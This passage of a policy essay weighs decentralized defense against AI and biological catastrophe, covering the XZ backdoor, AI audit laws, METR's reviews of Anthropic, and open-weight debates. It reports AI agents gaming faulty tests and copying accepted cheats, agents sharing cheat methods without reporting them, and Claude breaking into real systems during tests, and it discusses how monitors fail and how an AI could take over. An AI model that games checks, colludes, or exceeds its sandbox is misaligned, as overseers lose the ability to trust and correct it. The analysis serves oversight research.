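Open-source software relies on the same principle, since anyone can inspect the code. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes a broad consensus among security researchers that openness usually protects better than secrecy. It also cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who says this works only if people actually study the code and fix the flaws promptly. But people who benefit from free software have little incentive to do their share of that work.

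The XZ Utils backdoor nearly showed how badly this can go wrong. Many Linux systems use this compression tool, which one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. In 2022, other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a trusted maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden backdoor. It would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in.

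Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing the speed of a database when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published a warning on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first release that contained it. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

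It mattered that XZ Utils was open source, because Freund didn't work on it and needed nobody's permission to examine the code. With a closed product, he could have reported a slow login and waited for the company to investigate, and the employee handling his report might have been the saboteur.

But Freund found the backdoor because it was slow, and no code reviewer had caught it. A more efficient one might have spread to servers around the world. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository, where reviewers would normally look. An automatic comparison of the two would have revealed the extra script, and several organizations could run such comparisons independently. That would be more dependable than relying on another curious engineer, though it wouldn't expose a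 backdoor that was in both places.

### People who report what they see

Employees often know about a danger long before any outsider could detect it. Whistleblowing is most useful against large projects because they need many people. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous secret independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 87 percent if 200 people know, but only 5 percent if five do. Whistleblowers therefore offer little protection against a lone attacker, but they can expose a dangerous company or government project, which surveillance of ordinary citizens would not.

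Western governments learned the true scale of the secret Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. That was more than 15 years after the program's expansion began, even though it employed tens of thousands of people who might have reported it. When people are afraid and each knows only a small part of a program, each person's chance of reporting it can be far smaller than 1 percent.

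Private employers have milder ways to discourage reports. OpenAI used to tell departing staff that they could lose vested shares if they didn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. It said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the condition in May 2024 after the news site Vox reported it.

Aviation has a gentler way of handling mistakes that people would rather not admit. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

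The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove names before sharing the lessons. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. The program has received more than two million reports.

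The number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. But it does show that professionals will admit mistakes to a body that can't punish them. Laboratories and AI developers could report near misses to a similar body. They would still need a separate regulator for serious violations, since someone who deliberately hides a danger has no reason to file a confidential report.

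### Audits by permission

American states have begun to require some of this from AI developers. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report dangers to the authorities, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), New York will allow 72 hours and fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies the law covers, which bring in $500 million a year. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits.

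| Arrangement | Legal force | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks and faster incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law that takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | A yearly check by an independent auditor |
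| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Agreement between the two organizations | Published conclusions, sometimes without the evidence |

Until the Illinois audits begin, outside review depends largely on what companies allow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

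The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check for evidence that the company had left out. Anthropic could also have removed passages or blocked publication. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. METR had already criticized the company under such an arrangement in May, when METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

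The terms improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication under the new terms. The company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

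METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that these redactions removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still tell readers that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers still have to take much of this on trust, though they are now trusting METR as well as Anthropic.

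Preparing for an audit can itself reveal problems. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. While gathering material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

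One company's willingness to cooperate doesn't commit its competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment in which Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part, but a company can decline to join the next one. Compulsory audits would solve that problem, but auditors would still need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardized claims an auditor could confirm or refute. AI auditors have no equivalent of the bank statements that accountants use to check a company's books. If the Illinois audits started today, auditors could establish whether a developer had followed its own safety plan much more easily than whether the plan was good enough.

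### When the watchers copy one another

After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years. Software narrowed the search to 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team observes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. As AI agents do more of the world's work, other agents will probably have to do much of the monitoring.

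The Foresight Institute's "mutually suspicious" network relies on its parts to act against any part that goes rogue. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI agents working together may copy the offender instead. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in total, each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

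When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among those who saw a cheat labeled accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from telling agents how acceptance worked, which led some to cheat before they had seen anyone else do it. In an experiment where every agent was told this, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent.

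Catching cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Vaid also tested warnings from honest agents. In teams where one agent had cheated and nobody had yet accepted its code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective after the code had been accepted. In a separate experiment, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning if they had seen the cheat accepted, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label.

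These results are a serious problem for agents that are supposed to police one another while doing the same work. They are weaker evidence against a separate reviewer, since the one in the experiment was good at spotting cheats. But Vaid didn't test whether reviewers would become lenient after seeing other reviewers approve cheats. Also, every task was a programming problem with a flaw that made honest success impossible, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work.

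Adding more watchers helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a system averages the ratings of n watchers, and r is the correlation between any two watchers' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average is then only as reliable as that of this many independent watchers:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

With a correlation of 0.1 between watchers, 256 of them are worth about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two, and adding a million more wouldn't raise the number above two. Layers of defense that share a flaw have the same weakness.

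Copies of one AI model have the same training and may accept the same excuse. Most of Vaid's agents were copies of a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, from a different developer, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That supports using watchers from several developers, but Claude models aren't always the honest ones. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

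Agents that see wrongdoing may also be the ones least likely to report it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The foundation suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so most of the agents that saw the cheating were also taking part in it.

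A monitoring system could avoid some of these problems by having each watcher record a verdict before seeing anyone else's, and by letting honest agents raise an alarm before the system accepts any work. Its operators could then plant violations and count how often all the watchers miss the same one.

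## Which risks would decentralized defense fail to contain?

Critics expect decentralized defense to fail against threats such as a weapon nobody has imagined or a government that runs its own laboratories, and its supporters concede part of the argument. Testers can plant violations to measure how often watchers miss an attack that somebody has already thought of, but these tests can't measure how a defense would perform against such threats.

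### Weapons with no affordable defense

Differential technological development changes the order in which inventions arrive, so it can't provide lasting protection if no protective invention is possible. Bostrom calls a world "permanently vulnerable" if it has no way to protect itself from a weapon and never loses the ability to build it. If such a weapon brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50 percent after 69 years. If funders delay the weapon by 20 years, people avoid the risk for those years but face the same odds afterward.

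The worst weapons of this kind would be what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", which are simple to follow, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern. He doesn't claim to know that any exist. But he argues that someone who understands the science can search directly for dangerous arrangements of molecules, while random natural processes have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, even over billions of years. He therefore rejects the common argument that a truly easy recipe would have happened by accident long ago and killed everyone.

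He also shows how much people's safety from nuclear weapons depends on one obstacle, the difficulty of getting plutonium. Electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000, and one large American bomb cost roughly $8,000 per kiloton. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, thought one crude design was so simple that he refused to describe it. That design still required plutonium, which is hard to make and which governments control. An easier way to make plutonium would remove most of the protection.

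The best reply is that a technology's danger depends partly on the defenses in place, as Bostrom and Nielsen agree. Clean air and broadly effective vaccines could therefore make some dangerous recipes ineffective before anyone discovers them. No such defense would work against a homemade bomb that could destroy a city. People could prevent such an attack only by watching everyone or by not discovering how to build the bomb. Nielsen has begun to doubt that scientists should explore basic science openly and aggressively forever, but he doesn't know what should replace that principle.

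He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire abilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing. He sees a range of possibilities between the two. Decentralized defense could work in much of that range, but not at Bostrom's extreme.

### Six years instead of fifty

AI safety researchers objected that very powerful AI might arrive before people could build all the defenses Buterin wanted. He found this the most compelling response to his first essay. Half a century would be enough time, the researchers argued, but AI might match human abilities within three years and greatly exceed them three years after that. In that case, governments would also have to slow the dangerous work, even if this upset powerful people.

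Buterin proposes starting with liability and then, if necessary, using the weekly chip permits to gain a year or two. He argues that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

A pause without that urgency would achieve little. Suppose owners add air cleaning to 3 percent of buildings a year, reaching 18 percent after six years. A two-year pause would raise the total to 24 percent at the same pace, or to 78 percent if it came with a mobilization that equipped 30 percent of buildings a year. Most of the benefit comes from the mobilization, which switching off chips doesn't guarantee.

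AI could also speed up some work much more than other work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Progress would be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, and slower in fields that need long experiments, such as drug development. Institutions might hardly speed up. In 2020, American regulators met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

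To show how this would affect political decisions, the paper describes a twentieth century running ten times as fast, in which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier.

Software defenses might keep up with such a pace, since AI can already write proofs and software fixes, but ventilation systems, respirator factories and vaccine trials probably couldn't. A sensible response is to begin the slow physical work now, before anyone knows how quickly AI will advance. Most of it would also help against natural diseases.

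### Who should have the strongest AI?

Decentralized defense requires many people to have capable AI, but attackers can download any model that defenders can. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that on the current path companies will openly release highly capable models. They think this would drastically increase the danger from malicious people, for example by helping them develop biological weapons. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

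Events in the second half of 2026 gave both sides new arguments. In the summer, the release of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 set off an intense argument in the United States. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes it as a year's worth of unresolved policy debate in a single news cycle. In early December, following recent advances in cryptography, US agencies and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) warns that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody considered in advance. He thinks some could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Such a lead gives defenders time to upgrade their security before these abilities become widely available.

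A ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement one, and how it would affect countries that want control over their own technology. The United States could stop its companies from publishing or hosting such models, but it couldn't delete copies in other countries. Law-abiding Americans might then lose tools that foreign attackers still had.

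Restricting the strongest AI to a few companies creates a different danger. Buterin argues that countries and institutions would come to depend on those companies, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere because published models reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people defensive tools.

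In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Gold (2026) proposes a law that would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow the AI race, and it might, since competitors could run each new model on the day of its release. But the law wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally, so it would give them a reason to keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public during Project Glasswing. If other companies did the same, the public could fall further behind them.

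Buterin also suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which several countries would each hold part of a model's weights, so that no single organization would control all of it.

| Arrangement | What attackers can use | Who controls the strongest released model |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights at release | The full model, with its safeguards stripped out | Everyone |
| Closed model sold as a service | Only what the developer fails to notice and block | One company |
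| Open weights after a delay | An older model, once defenders have had time to prepare | One company, until the delay ends |
| Weights split among countries | Only what the joint operators fail to block | Several countries together |

Delaying open release seems the best compromise while models mostly help with attacks that defenders can prepare for. A delay wouldn't be enough for a model that could teach people an attack with no defense, because releasing that model late would still be a disaster.

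### Should careful companies race?

The danger of concentration is greatest if a company deliberately tries to get far ahead. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this idea in *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that people, companies and countries worried about AI should stop developing it whatever their competitors do. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition and summarizes his argument from a critic's position. Alexander most wants a global pause (Plan A) but thinks it probably won't happen. In his view, humanity's survival may then depend on everything else (Plan C), which has worse odds if the most careful developers have already quit.

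Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable forms of stopping would probably help even under Plan C.

Buterin replied in November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes Plan C as four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously, meaning the problem of giving AI goals that match human values, race to widen their lead over those that don't.
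2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Buterin bases his objection on one of Alexander's own essays, in which Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing for a lead is not asymmetric in this way, because any group convinced of its own goodness can do it. If several companies adopted Plan C, each might treat the others' progress as a threat, and the plan would become one more race. Plan C also depends on the leader being able to keep control of its AI under great pressure.

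Alexander answered that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the second might fail, but denied that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails, and pointed out that people who hate war don't ask Ukraine to stop fighting. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

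Pace's comparison fits better in one respect, because a company building superintelligence puts bystanders at risk even if its motives are good. But a careful company can't use the comparison to decide what to do when nobody can stop the others.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company stop research on more capable AI, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its competitors don't follow. Irving admits that the promise to resume would be awkward to keep, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether its pause was influencing anyone. The company could reduce the ambiguity by announcing in advance how long it would wait and what it would count as a response.

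Plan C closely resembles Drexler's "leading force" from 1986, which was also supposed to get decisively ahead and then protect everyone. Both plans require the rest of the world to trust the leader when it is hardest to restrain. A conditional pause requires less trust, because outsiders could check whether training had stopped if the company let them inspect its data centers.

### Governments that exempt themselves

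Buterin thinks any safety rule a government passes will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. The European Union's AI Act already does this in part, since it doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

States can also avoid many of the checks that would stop a lone attacker. In the earlier example, DNA companies, laboratories and air filters each stopped 90 percent of attempts, so one in 1,000 got through. A government can make its own DNA in its own laboratories, so only the filters would remain and one attempt in ten would get through.

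Physical protection is therefore the most dependable decentralized defense against states. A state would also find it harder to make exceptions to Buterin's all-or-nothing chip permits than to a law, but the permits would not cover chips made for its military without the required component.

Treaties sometimes constrain militaries directly. International inspectors have watched members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. But inspectors concluded that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined the convention. Most armies also had little use for chemical weapons by the time they gave them up, whereas they will probably see more use for advanced AI.

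### An attacker smarter than the defenders

Buterin considers three ways an AI might take over the world and proposes a defense against each. Secure software would stop it from hacking computers, protection against disease would stop it from spreading a plague, and better public information would stop it from manipulating people.

Barnett and Scher say defensive technology would have to be effective in every relevant domain, which they call a very strong requirement. If defenses in ten domains each had an independent 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be about 60 percent. A superintelligent AI could look for the weakest defense, or attack through an eleventh domain that people had overlooked.

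Some defenses should hold up better than others against a very capable AI. A mathematical proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including those only a superintelligence would think of, and an air filter traps particles no matter who designed them. The AI would have to get around these protections, perhaps by exploiting a mistake in the specification or bribing someone to switch off the filter. Defenses that depend on human judgment should hold up worst, because the AI could be far better at persuasion than people are at resisting it.

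Defenders would have AI too, but they could rely on it only if it shared their goals. Barnett and Scher argue that continued development can end well only if alignment is relatively easy. Buterin doesn't expect defense to be enough in the long run. He wants developers to build AI as a tool that people direct, then connect it ever more closely to human brains, so that any eventual superintelligence is partly human. This plan is far more speculative than defenses such as air filters, and he offers no schedule for it.

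### Resilience or a halt

Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Under "Light-Touch", private companies stay in charge with limited regulation, much as they are now, and d/acc is one hope for making this approach safe. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. Under "Off Switch" and "Halt", the world would develop the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them, possibly for decades.

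| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment. They call Light-Touch "extremely unsafe", partly because they expect biological weapons to remain much easier to make than to defend against. They concede that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. A supporter of decentralization might ask why a global power to stop AI carries no greater risk of a lasting bad regime than the present arrangement does.

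The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take almost the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new methods slowly. They recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Many of their defenses would operate outside the AI model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, but the recipient's email system can check for signs of fraud. They warn that limiting AI to a few approved developers would create single points of failure.

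Slow adoption of AI supports the case for decentralized defense less than it first appears to. It gives society time to adjust, but a hospital that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to install the defenses, while attackers can use AI without waiting for institutional approval.

Much of the disagreement is about which disasters people have in mind. Societies can recover from fraud, power failures and even a bad epidemic, and learn from each one. Barnett and Scher worry about a superintelligence that people can't stop, which societies could not recover from. Resilience isn't enough if that danger is real and near, but if it is remote, a halt to its development would give up decades of medical and economic progress and create a powerful institution for little benefit.

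### Control at a few chokepoints

The two approaches can be combined. Independent parties would provide most of the protection, while a central authority would control only a few things needed to cause a catastrophe, such as DNA synthesis or large numbers of AI chips. Bostrom's narrower proposals, which include having a few closely monitored DNA suppliers, are an example. Barnett and Scher think strong supply chain controls would make defensive acceleration more workable, though governments would have to be much more involved.

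Such controls work best with few suppliers, which conflicts with another safeguard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries so that no one can monopolize advanced AI. Each additional country makes a monopoly less likely, but also adds a government that could refuse to join a pause. The countries could resolve this conflict by signing an agreement about pauses before they build the data centers, while they still need one another's equipment.

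The chokepoints also tend to disappear. A 2024 California bill that never became law would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a model comparable to the best for about $6 million.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that required 100,000 chips today would require about 400 in five years and about two in ten years. Inspectors could begin with a few large data centers but would eventually have to check individual offices. A halt might slow this trend by slowing research into better methods, but enforcing that could mean monitoring researchers. Narrow central control is therefore much more promising for a pause of a year or two than for a halt that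 lasts decades.

### Powers that expire

A government can call a power temporary and still keep it for decades. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, so emergencies usually continue.

South Africa's constitution puts the burden on those who want to prolong a state of emergency. An emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension lasts at most three months, and every one after the first needs a larger majority, 60 percent of the members.

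The same principle could apply to AI chips. Any one of Buterin's three international bodies could prolong a pause indefinitely. In a safer version, one body could start an eight-week pause, but extending it would require two bodies, and continuing it beyond a year would require all three. However, a single compromised body could then end a justified pause after a year.

Buterin suggests that inconvenience would help keep the system from spreading to personal devices, because people wouldn't tolerate laptops that had to go online every week to keep working. That may once have been a good safeguard, but most phones and laptops now go online every day without their owners noticing. The all-or-nothing design is a stronger safeguard, because a government couldn't use the permits against its critics without shutting down its own data centers.

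Even a well-designed limit fails if officials can avoid it by using a different law. During the Covid pandemic, South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend it one month at a time without a vote in the Assembly, and it stayed in force for about two years. Limits on an AI shutdown would likewise have to cover every other law that a government could use to switch off the same machines.
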